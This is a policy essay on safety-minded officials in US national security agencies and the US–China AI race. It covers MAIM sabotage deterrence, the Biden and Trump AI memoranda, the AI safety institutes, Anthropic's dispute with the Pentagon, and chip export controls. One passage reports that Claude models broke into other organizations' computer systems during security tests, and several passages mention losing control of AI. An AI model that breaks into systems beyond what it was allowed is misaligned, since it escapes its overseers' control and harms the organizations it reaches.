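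That October, in a framework published with Biden's memorandum, the White House banned agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. On November 16, Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, and the two agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. CSIS thinks the subject probably came up at the Geneva talks. If so, the talks, the American rule and the joint statement look like parts of a single six-month effort.

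Insiders' credit for this is easy to overstate. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up nothing new in Lima. The two presidents did not say how either country would check on the other. Xi's public commitment was still useful because Chinese officials can now cite it if their military proposes something reckless.

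Anything more ambitious is hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and the same model can plan deliveries or bombing raids.

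In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that inspecting military AI would expose too many military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as separate hardware, that would make military systems recognizable. For now, Fujimoto and Benz favor confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their activities without agreeing to limit them.

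Contact also depends heavily on who is president. Trump and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails" two years after Lima, which shows that the channel can recover under a president who had little sympathy for his predecessor's AI policy. But there is no public evidence that safety-minded insiders brought the agreement about.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the language of national security to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. All three were outside government, but security officials knew Schmidt well because he had chaired the National Security Commission on AI.

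The three argued that a country racing for superintelligence would provoke its rivals into stopping it. China would see an American project coming and expect to end up at the mercy of the United States, or of an AI that the Americans had failed to control. It would then sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on training runs at first and missiles against data centers if those failed. American leaders would foresee this and not start the project, even if they did not trust China.

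Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, MAIM requires a country to act before its rival succeeds, when it may be unsure how close the rival is.

Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing needed something to make a race unattractive even to a country whose rival holds back. The threat of sabotage could do this. How well it works depends on how likely the sabotage is, and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has tried to estimate that. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the theory into three claims:

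1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If that happens too, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which Delaney does not mention. A confrontation is therefore about two-thirds as likely as a slowdown. Those are poor odds for a policy meant to keep the peace, although the estimates are rough and a confrontation need not become a war.

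Most of the objections concern whether China would attack. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons may protect China even from a superintelligent opponent, in which case it has less to fear. Mueller's point about perception partly answers this, since frightened leaders may act on a danger that isn't real. Another objection is that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not notice the danger in time. Delaney replies that China spies on American AI effectively and would probably have months or years to see what was happening.

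Critics also point out that there is no clear line to cross. A nuclear strike is a definite event, but the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. Defenders answer that uncertainty can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, so it is more careful. China could also start with small acts of sabotage, which would show Washington where the line was.

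China would also have to expect severe retaliation for missile strikes on American soil. Cyberattacks are less risky but may not cause a long enough delay. The United States could move its AI underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney thinks this would be slow and expensive, and that today's data centers are easy targets.

It is doubtful that MAIM calms the race. The theory gives officials who distrust China a reason to reject a crash program, while most other arguments for restraint give them little. But it works only if Beijing believes that superintelligence would be decisive. Chinese leaders don't appear to believe this now, and Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes making China more worried about a race to superintelligence. China might respond by agreeing to slow down, or by starting an AGI program, which it has not done so far.

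MAIM also conflicts with good security. Delaney suggests that its supporters should not pursue the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that rivals can see what American laboratories are doing and disrupt it without using missiles. An insider could hardly help a company keep Chinese spies out while arguing that some should get in. Both governments would also have to prepare attacks on each other's data centers, and each would have trouble telling preparations for deterrence from preparations for war. Adopting MAIM would replace one kind of arms race with another. The theory is most useful as a warning about what a Manhattan Project might provoke.

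### What became of the memorandum

Biden signed his memorandum less than three months before leaving office. Even the 90-day tasks were due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration, and most of the testing work was due in the spring and summer. The people who had worked to get those instructions into the memorandum therefore depended on a new administration to carry them out.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, but the memorandum survived until June 5, 2026, when Trump replaced it. The White House complained in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the old memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates." Trump still kept parts of it.

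| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Lead in safe AI, use it with safeguards, and build international governance | A "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries |
| Testing | AI Safety Institute for public models, with classified tests by the NSA and the Department of Energy | Standard test methods from the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director |
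| Protecting AI companies | Counterintelligence against theft | Shared intelligence, help with vetting staff, and stronger data center security |
| Dangers from AI systems | Misuse, accidents and malicious autonomous behavior | Unreliable systems, and suppliers able to switch them off |
| Other countries | Global norms, developed with allies and international bodies | Sharing findings about foreign AI threats with allies |

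Testing and security survived because an administration that wants to win also wants AI that works and that China can't steal. Trump even ordered research into making AI steerable and controllable, which safety researchers also want. The parts that would have restrained the United States, or committed it to work with others, did much worse. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* points out that Trump put nothing in place of the framework that had banned some uses of AI and required precautions for others.

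Observers disagree about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare sees growing caution, but his best evidence is an executive order Trump had signed three days earlier. It lets the NSA decide which models are powerful enough to need attention and set up a voluntary government review of them before release. Both accounts are plausible, since the administration was speeding up its own use of AI while becoming more nervous about what private companies released.

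The review revives an idea that Biden had assigned to the AI Safety Institute, but now an intelligence agency decides which models the review covers. People who want to influence the testing of advanced AI in 2026 may need to work at the NSA, where outsiders will find it much harder to see what they achieve.

### What became of the institutes

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. That June, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on foreign AI, which led to the DeepSeek tests. Chris Fall later became director but resigned in July 2026 after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who heads the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, would fill in.

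By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center still assesses the safety of new AI models, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that no longer publishes its research.

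The end of publication makes the race harder to calm, because published test results can correct what Congress, companies and foreign governments believe. Now only the White House learns the results, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force can use or ignore them without anyone outside knowing.

Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The word "safety" had become a political liability in both countries, but testing for weapons and cyberattack risks had not. Safety-minded staff probably helped their work survive by tying it to national security, but they also made it easier for later officials to direct the same testers' work at China.

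### Anthropic's conditions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen to someone who sets conditions instead of giving advice. Former OpenAI employees worried about AI safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company later sold its Claude models to the security agencies. It loosened its usual terms for them but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

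In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him three days to agree, but Amodei refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion.

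Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the government's actions illegal. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her conclusion that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real reason to think it would sabotage its model. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a procurement law. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that the contract dispute and Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

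Lin's ruling was still in force after the appeals court's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argued in late November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for the courts before finding another supplier. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the deal but called the threatened action against Anthropic terrible. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak (2026) wrote that OpenAI's contract also forbids domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. He put more faith in OpenAI's technical safeguards and on-site engineers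 than in the contract's wording.

Readers of Barak's post doubted that OpenAI could enforce these limits. A contractor usually can't quit a contract even if the government breaks its terms, and analyzing data for surveillance may look just like analyzing it for anything else. Barak replied that *mass* surveillance would require getting around the safeguards on a large scale, which would make it easier to detect. The readers have the better argument if the Pentagon acts in bad faith, because the work is classified and OpenAI may never see the records it would need to detect a violation.

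Trump's June memorandum then turned Hegseth's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or change an AI system the military depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The White House justified the new approach partly by saying that America's competitors were deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," thus using the race as an argument against letting an American company insist on oversight.

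Anthropic's two conditions had nothing to do with slowing a race with China. The company also had money, lawyers and a product that many federal agencies went on using, while an official who refuses to work on a program has none of these and is easier to replace. The case suggests that insiders will usually do better by giving advice that helps their agency get something it already wants, such as reliable AI. That limits how much they can calm a race, because they have the least influence when their superiors most want to go faster.

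## How people inside agencies could feed the race

A safety-minded insider who cannot slow a program may still help it advance, even while acting in good faith and holding the same views as before. The insider might make a threat more believable, describe a risky system in reassuring terms, or stay in the job while more skeptical colleagues leave.

Gideon Futerman, who later wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Corin Katzke, gave a similar warning in 2024. He listed Matheny at RAND and Christiano at the AI Safety Institute among the people through whom the AI safety community could spread in government either the idea that AI endangers humanity or the idea that it endangers the nation. He offered no evidence that either man had spread the idea of a national threat. He was criticizing Leopold Aschenbrenner, who held no government post.

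### Expert authority and *Situational Awareness*

Most officials cannot judge whether AGI is near, so they rely on people who seem to know. Safety researchers are unusually persuasive when they say that AI could decide wars. Unlike a contractor, who may be trying to sell something, a researcher who would like AI to slow down has no obvious reason to exaggerate its military value.

The best-documented example of expert authority at work comes from outside government. Aschenbrenner addressed the security establishment with authority he had gained at an AI company. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He published *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, after leaving the company, and was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis, according to Lawfare. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational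 Awareness"* (2024) noted his roots in effective altruism.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead lost 292 soldiers while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. China was well behind in 2024, but he expected it to catch up by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms.

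Aschenbrenner did worry about losing control of AI. He wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. This would be possible with a lead of two years but not two months. He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." He reasoned that if two governments believed in AGI enough to fear it, each would also want to build it first, and either could quickly break out of an agreement.

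He reduced his position to three tenets in *V. Parting Thoughts*: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up." In *IV. The Project* he predicted that some kind of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure location. He said this claim was mainly descriptive, and that the project would come whether people liked it or not.

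Futerman replied that the essay would help bring about the project it predicted. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity." Of seven uses of "existential," three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to AGI's danger to humanity. In the terms of securitization theory, Aschenbrenner was a securitizing actor. He named China as the threat, the United States and the free world as the things to protect, and a national project as the extraordinary measure.

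The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasized, but they are weak evidence of anything else. Someone who wants to persuade generals will use their vocabulary, and the essay also devotes a section to controlling superintelligent AI, a problem that exists with or without China.

Futerman's objections to the reasoning are better. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner argued in a circle, rejecting a pause because superintelligence is a matter of national security, then defending the national security approach partly by saying that a pause is "not the way." Futerman also argued that if AGI needs a computing cluster so expensive that only a national emergency could pay for it, then not declaring an emergency would be an easy way to gain time. That argument is weaker now that American technology companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year without any such declaration.

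The main disagreement is about what a government would do with a lead. Aschenbrenner's case for safety depends on officials being willing to give up some of it. Futerman expected that officials who saw AI as a matter of national survival would keep going, as the Manhattan Project did after Germany's bomb program failed. Aschenbrenner was also much more confident than most safety researchers that a few months of concentrated work could solve the control problem. If solving it would take ten years, a two-year lead would help little, even if the government were willing to use it for safety work.

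Futerman's readers were divided. One said Aschenbrenner's essay had convinced them that working through national security was the approach most likely to succeed, and that Futerman's critique had left them "a little chastened." Another agreed that Aschenbrenner had ignored the alternatives but thought nobody had shown that they would work. A third was coming around to Aschenbrenner's side, because political opposition seemed to block everything except outreach to national security officials. Futerman replied that national security had a poor record and that Republicans cared about other things too. The third reader then asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity was likely to succeed.

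Aschenbrenner's essay did reach people who advise the government. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites it alongside the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project and a post by Ivanka Trump. The citation shows that Gladstone had read the essay, but not that the essay changed the company's views. Gladstone warned that Chinese-made components could be used to covertly sabotage American data centers, but said this was no reason not to proceed.

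People who favor working inside government can reply that officials will find experts anyway. Company executives have been warning Washington about Chinese AGI since at least 2017, and they have more to gain from a race than a researcher on a government salary. If everyone who fears a catastrophe refused to work in government, officials would hear about AGI mainly from people who sell AI. This is a good argument, but it is strongest for insiders who dispute the executives' claims. An insider who repeats those claims gives officials a second, apparently independent, reason to believe them.

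### Losing the warning

Suppose an adviser writes a ten-page memo saying that AGI could decide wars and that nobody knows how to control it, and a staff member has to cut it to one page for a deputy secretary. The claim about wars supports a budget request, while the claim about control supports a delay. The warning about control could be left out of the summary even if nobody tried to suppress it.

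Aschenbrenner's reasoning about treaties suggests why it is hard to warn officials about AGI without making them want it. An official who does not believe AGI will be powerful has no reason to fear it, so the adviser has to start by explaining its power, which is also what attracts people to it.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a January memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), makes the case for AGI without the warning. SCSP, the successor to the National Security Commission on AI, proposed several parallel "Manhattan-styled programs." SCSP reasoned that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country could make more than one attempt. Under its plan, a general would lead the construction of a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and the National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt,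 or delay" AGI systems that others had turned against the United States.

The SCSP did not mention alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) or the possibility of losing control of the system. But it wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to cooperate with other countries on AGI security, so it regarded AGI as dangerous in the wrong hands. Among its evidence of Chinese ambition, it cited two research institutes in Beijing. It described one as dedicated to "safe and controllable" AGI, but did not recommend that the United States do similar work.

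The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 included no safety tests for AGI in its proposal, but it did ask government auditors to investigate whether safety certifications for Chinese medical devices and consumer products were reliable.

An insider's warning could have been lost before it reached these documents, but they don't show that anyone gave one. The people who wrote them may never have been worried about control. To confirm the doubters' account, someone would have to find a safety-minded insider's memo and trace what happened to it up the chain of command, and no such record is public.

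Some warnings have survived. President Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered tests for autonomous malicious behavior, and President Trump's replacement for it still called for research into making AI controllable. Insiders may be best placed to keep a warning in a document, because they can object when a colleague cuts it. They can also tie it to something the agency wants, for instance by putting a test in the program's schedule instead of a caution in the introduction.

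### Reassuring words for risky systems

Military engineers have long used terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming," and AI companies now use them too. If the companies mean something weaker by them, an official may approve a system because the terms are familiar. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that this is happening, and call it "safety revisionism."

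Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard of comparison from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. In Starr's view, engineers estimate how likely a system is to hurt people, and society decides, through its elected representatives and regulators, how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that nobody has set a comparable limit for AI, so the companies that build it are choosing their own.

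Traditional safety engineering also requires a specific use and a measurable target. The strictest of four standard levels allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and the most lenient allows one failure in ten. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its target in a particular setting. AI companies have instead proposed to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe," without giving a number or defining the catastrophe.

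The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond, but AI companies usually use it to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful. Khlaaf and Myers West consider general tests of this kind nearly useless for defense. They point out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and that nobody certifies vehicles in general.

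They describe the consequences at the Pentagon, where Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defense. It ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and few public details about testing, but the Navy's chief information officer recommended against using commercial models in operations. They also describe how Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to translate intercepted communications, although such models handle Arabic poorly. An Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, so it missed children without phones and people whose batteries had died.

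Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about the vocabulary, because an official who has spent a career with safety cases for aircraft could easily misunderstand a safety case for a chatbot. They also argue that unreliable AI would make a military weaker, which should appeal to people who want to beat China.

But most of their evidence comes from companies' published policies. They do not show an official approving a weapon because of a misleading safety case, and they say little about safety-minded agency staff. The Gaza examples show an army using poorly tested AI, which armies can do without help from AI safety researchers.

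The paper also treats a very mixed group as if it had one aim. Khlaaf and Myers West write that "AI safety" proponents are working to speed up the adoption of AI in defense. This is true of some companies, but the Future of Life Institute has called an AGI race suicidal and asked for compulsory safety rules. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite an article by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt as an example of arms-race reasoning, but that same month Hendrycks and Schmidt argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke sabotage.

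Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss concerns about what AI systems might do on their own as speculative. That position was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, because Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. Traditional methods rely on engineers being able to say in advance what a system is for, which is hard to do for a general-purpose model that takes its own steps toward a goal. The newer tests are meant to address this problem, even if companies have borrowed the wrong names for them.

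None of this requires safety specialists to leave government. Agencies that can't tell a strong safety case from a weak one need people who can. The methods that Khlaaf and Myers West want to restore came from Starr, who had helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and thought Truman was right to use it.

### Hiring, clearance and promotion

People who reject an agency's mission seldom apply to work there. Those who do apply need a clearance, good reviews from their supervisors and eventually a promotion, and small disadvantages at each stage add up. Suppose half of a large group of recruits doubt that the United States should race China, and one in four doubters wins each promotion, compared with one in three of the others, perhaps because the doubters are less eager for the assignments that get noticed. After three promotions, doubters would make up only about 30 percent of those who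 remain, even if nobody had changed their mind.

There is very little evidence about how strong this effect is among people who work on AI. The closest thing is Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness* that researchers on a government AGI project would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. These measures were meant to defend against Chinese spies, but they would also discourage researchers with doubts from joining and let managers remove someone for reasons no outsider could check.

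Selection among suppliers is easier to see. When Anthropic kept its conditions on military use, the Pentagon punished it and made a deal with OpenAI within hours. An official who watched this would have learned something about the kind of supplier the Pentagon prefers.

The careers of known insiders do not support the strongest version of the worry. The Commerce Department hired Christiano after he had warned for years about an AI catastrophe, and Matheny kept advancing while saying openly that he wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction. But someone can fear extinction and still want to stay ahead of China, as Matheny apparently does, so their success does not show that an open opponent of the rivalry would have done as well. Nobody publishes a list of the people agencies turned down.

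Even a strong selection effect is a poor reason for doubters to stay out, because if none of them apply, the agencies will have no doubters from the start. The effect is a better reason to favor short postings, such as the fellowships and loans described earlier, because someone with another job to return to needs a promotion less.

### Secrecy

A clearance gives insiders better evidence but limits how they can use it. If an analyst concludes from secret reports that China is nowhere near AGI, they can tell their superiors, but not the journalists who have heard the opposite. Resigning does not help much, because they must still protect classified information afterward. But senior officials who favor a program can release the facts that support it. Khlaaf and Myers West add that companies keep secret how a model works and armed forces keep secret how they use it, so hardly anyone outside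 can judge the two together.

Silence is hard to document, so most of the evidence here concerns people who did speak. Fujimoto and Benz argued for arms control while working at a national laboratory. Rajan (2025) warned in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI-powered weapons could escalate conflicts unexpectedly, fail in unfamiliar surroundings and weaken human oversight. The paper's disclaimer mentions the Army War College, which suggests that someone involved in it has a post there. People in defense can evidently publish criticism of where military AI is heading.

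Both papers deal with general policy, but secrecy rules forbid insiders to tell the public that a particular program is a mistake or that a particular estimate of China is wrong. Insiders may argue these points freely in private, and officials may be more willing to listen if they don't expect to read the argument in a newspaper. But members of Congress who vote on the funding may never hear it.

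### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) is the best public test of what one safety-minded insider can change, because Matheny was a member and the commission was unusually open. It held about 15 hours of public deliberations and posted more than 700 pages of drafts, according to its *Preface*. Congress told it to study national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, along with ethics, the risks of military use and several other subjects. Schmidt chaired the commission, and its other members included the chief executive of Oracle and the head of Amazon's cloud business. All fifteen members agreed on the final report, published in March 2021.

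The executive summary of the *Final Report* says that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025, and non-defense research spending to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Schmidt and Robert Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" with China. This is race framing, although the summary does not mention AGI and the commissioners said that the contest was unlike the race to the moon.

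The commissioners' main safety concern was reliability. They argued in the summary that if AI systems often failed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. Safety in this sense is a condition for using more AI, so it gives an agency a reason to test its systems but not to build fewer of them.

The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warned that AI weapons could escalate a conflict by accident, either because a system failed or because two systems interacted in an untested way. It recommended regular talks with China about this danger, and devices that would stop automatic escalation until a human stepped in. It also suggested sharing some safeguards with Russia and China, as the United States had shared technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s to prevent the unauthorized arming of nuclear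 weapons.

But the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that countries could not agree on a definition, that inspectors could not verify compliance without seeing secret code, and that Russia and China would probably ignore their promises. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) described a commission that focused on American leadership from the start but also warned about escalation.

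The United States and China later took steps that matched one of the calming recommendations. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to state in its next nuclear policy review that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and Washington to seek the same promise from Russia and China. At the time, Chinese representatives in unofficial talks were reluctant to say that Beijing would make that promise. The Pentagon included a commitment to human involvement in its 2022 review, and Xi Jinping agreed to human control in 2024. Other people wanted these commitments too, but events closely followed the order the commissioners had recommended.

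Matheny's contribution is much harder to identify. The commissioners wrote that biosecurity "must become a top-tier priority," which fits an interest he had pursued since 2002. But they were writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other organizations concerned with AI risk had asked them to cover pandemics in the final report. Another proposal, for an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, cites a report that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had published that January. Scharre said at a CNAS (2021) event that the Carnegie Corporation had paid for the report. People without a seat on the commission could thus get an idea into its final report within two months.

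Like any member, Matheny had some bargaining power because the others wanted a unanimous report. He could perhaps have traded his agreement for a paragraph on nuclear weapons or biosecurity. He could hardly have removed the contest with China, which followed from Congress's instructions and which the chairman wanted to win. Without him, the commission would almost certainly still have called for victory, but it was less certain to recommend the safeguards. In return, its call for victory carried the name of someone known for worrying about human extinction. That looks like a good bargain if he helped secure the nuclear recommendation, but nobody has shown that he did.

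### Whether the race needed their help

The timing suggests that insiders did not start the talk of a race. Congress gave the NSCAI its instructions on competitiveness in 2018, before CSET existed, and Altman had warned intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project a year earlier. One researcher who read Futerman's critique thought that military and economic incentives might do as much to make AI a security issue as anything people say. A valuable technology and a powerful rival would probably have led to talk of a race even if no effective altruists had worked in government.

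This argument is stronger for AI in general than for AGI. In 2021 the NSCAI wanted to win a broad technological competition, and by January 2025 its successor wanted several crash programs to acquire AGI. Between those dates, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close and would be decisive. People who feared an AI catastrophe had been saying for years that AGI would be immensely powerful, and some of them were by then advising the government. ChatGPT's success and AI companies' publicity probably did more to spread the belief, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

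The other general defense of insiders is that any agreement with China will need them. The NSCAI wanted the departments of Defense and Energy to invent ways of checking compliance with future limits on military AI. For example, a weapon might keep a tamper-proof record of its actions, which foreign inspectors could sample without learning how the weapon works. Designing such a system takes people who understand both AI and military secrets. If those who want a treaty refuse to work with the security agencies, they leave the technical work to people who may not care whether it succeeds.

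*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a project that many safety researchers would rather prevent. It proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development. One of its priorities is to keep checking whether the project is on track to solve alignment, which only specialists could do. But a ready-made safety plan also makes a government project easier to approve.

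### An example with invented numbers

Insiders may make the government more likely to treat AI as a security matter and may also improve its response when it does. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. In the example, the government races only if it treats AI as a security matter, and otherwise leaves AI to normal politics. A protective response means measures such as testing, better security and talks with China.

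| | Without insiders | With insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Government treats AI as a security matter | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those cases in which it races | 70% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a race | 28% | 30% |
| Overall chance of a protective response | 12% | 30% |
| AI stays in normal politics | 60% | 40% |

The chance of a race is the first row multiplied by the second. The insiders have made the security agencies much less inclined to race, but a race becomes slightly more likely because those agencies are in charge more often. To keep the chance of a race from rising, the insiders would have to bring the racing share down to about 47 percent (28 divided by 60).

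The chance of a protective response rises by 18 percentage points, and the chance of a race rises by 2. If leaving AI to normal politics does neither good nor harm, the insiders do more good than harm unless a race is more than nine times as bad as a protective response is good. A race that could end in catastrophe might well be that bad. If ordinary regulation would have worked as well as protective measures, the insiders bring no benefit and make a race more likely, because the combined chance of ordinary regulation and protective measures falls from 72 percent to 70.

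The answer is very different if the government had a 60 percent chance of treating AI as a security matter even without the insiders. The chance of a race without them would then be 42 percent, and their influence on the agencies would reduce it to 30 percent.

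## Chip export controls, where safety and rivalry point the same way

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep those chips out of China. People who fear an AI catastrophe have supported this policy alongside people who mainly want to beat China.

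### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first rules on October 7, 2022. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), companies now needed a license to sell China the most powerful chips, or parts for its supercomputers. To try to stop China from making such chips itself, BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a license before helping certain advanced Chinese plants. Exporters could expect BIS to refuse a license to supply Chinese-owned plants making logic chips at 16 nanometers or below (smaller is generally more advanced).

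Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just inside the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia slowed the links between chips to make the H800, which DeepSeek used. After BIS restricted the H800 in late 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which is weaker at training models but good at running finished ones. In 2024 BIS added the fast memory that AI chips depend on to the controls. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing worldwide and covered the weights of the most advanced closed American models.

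The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. It dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and in August it let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell its second-best chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). PYMNTS, a business news site, described the payment as a 25 percent tariff and called the new approach transactional.

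BIS tightened the controls later in 2026. At the end of May it confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a license wherever they are, though officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close (Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)). In November it restricted remote access, which had let Chinese companies avoid the limits on shipping by renting computing power from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." About 570 chips at the performance ceiling BIS set in January for sales to China would reach that threshold.

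### Who argued for them

The National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny sat, recommended in 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Matheny left the White House four months before the first rules came out. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, both formerly of CSET, also worked on technology in Biden's White House. People from safety-funded institutes were therefore close to the decision, but that doesn't show who drafted the rules or why. The 2022 press release quotes three Commerce officials and credits no outside analyst.

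The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that BIS, at a public briefing that October, tied the rules to a goal set by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible." People who want time for safety work and people who want to win the AI race can both support that goal.

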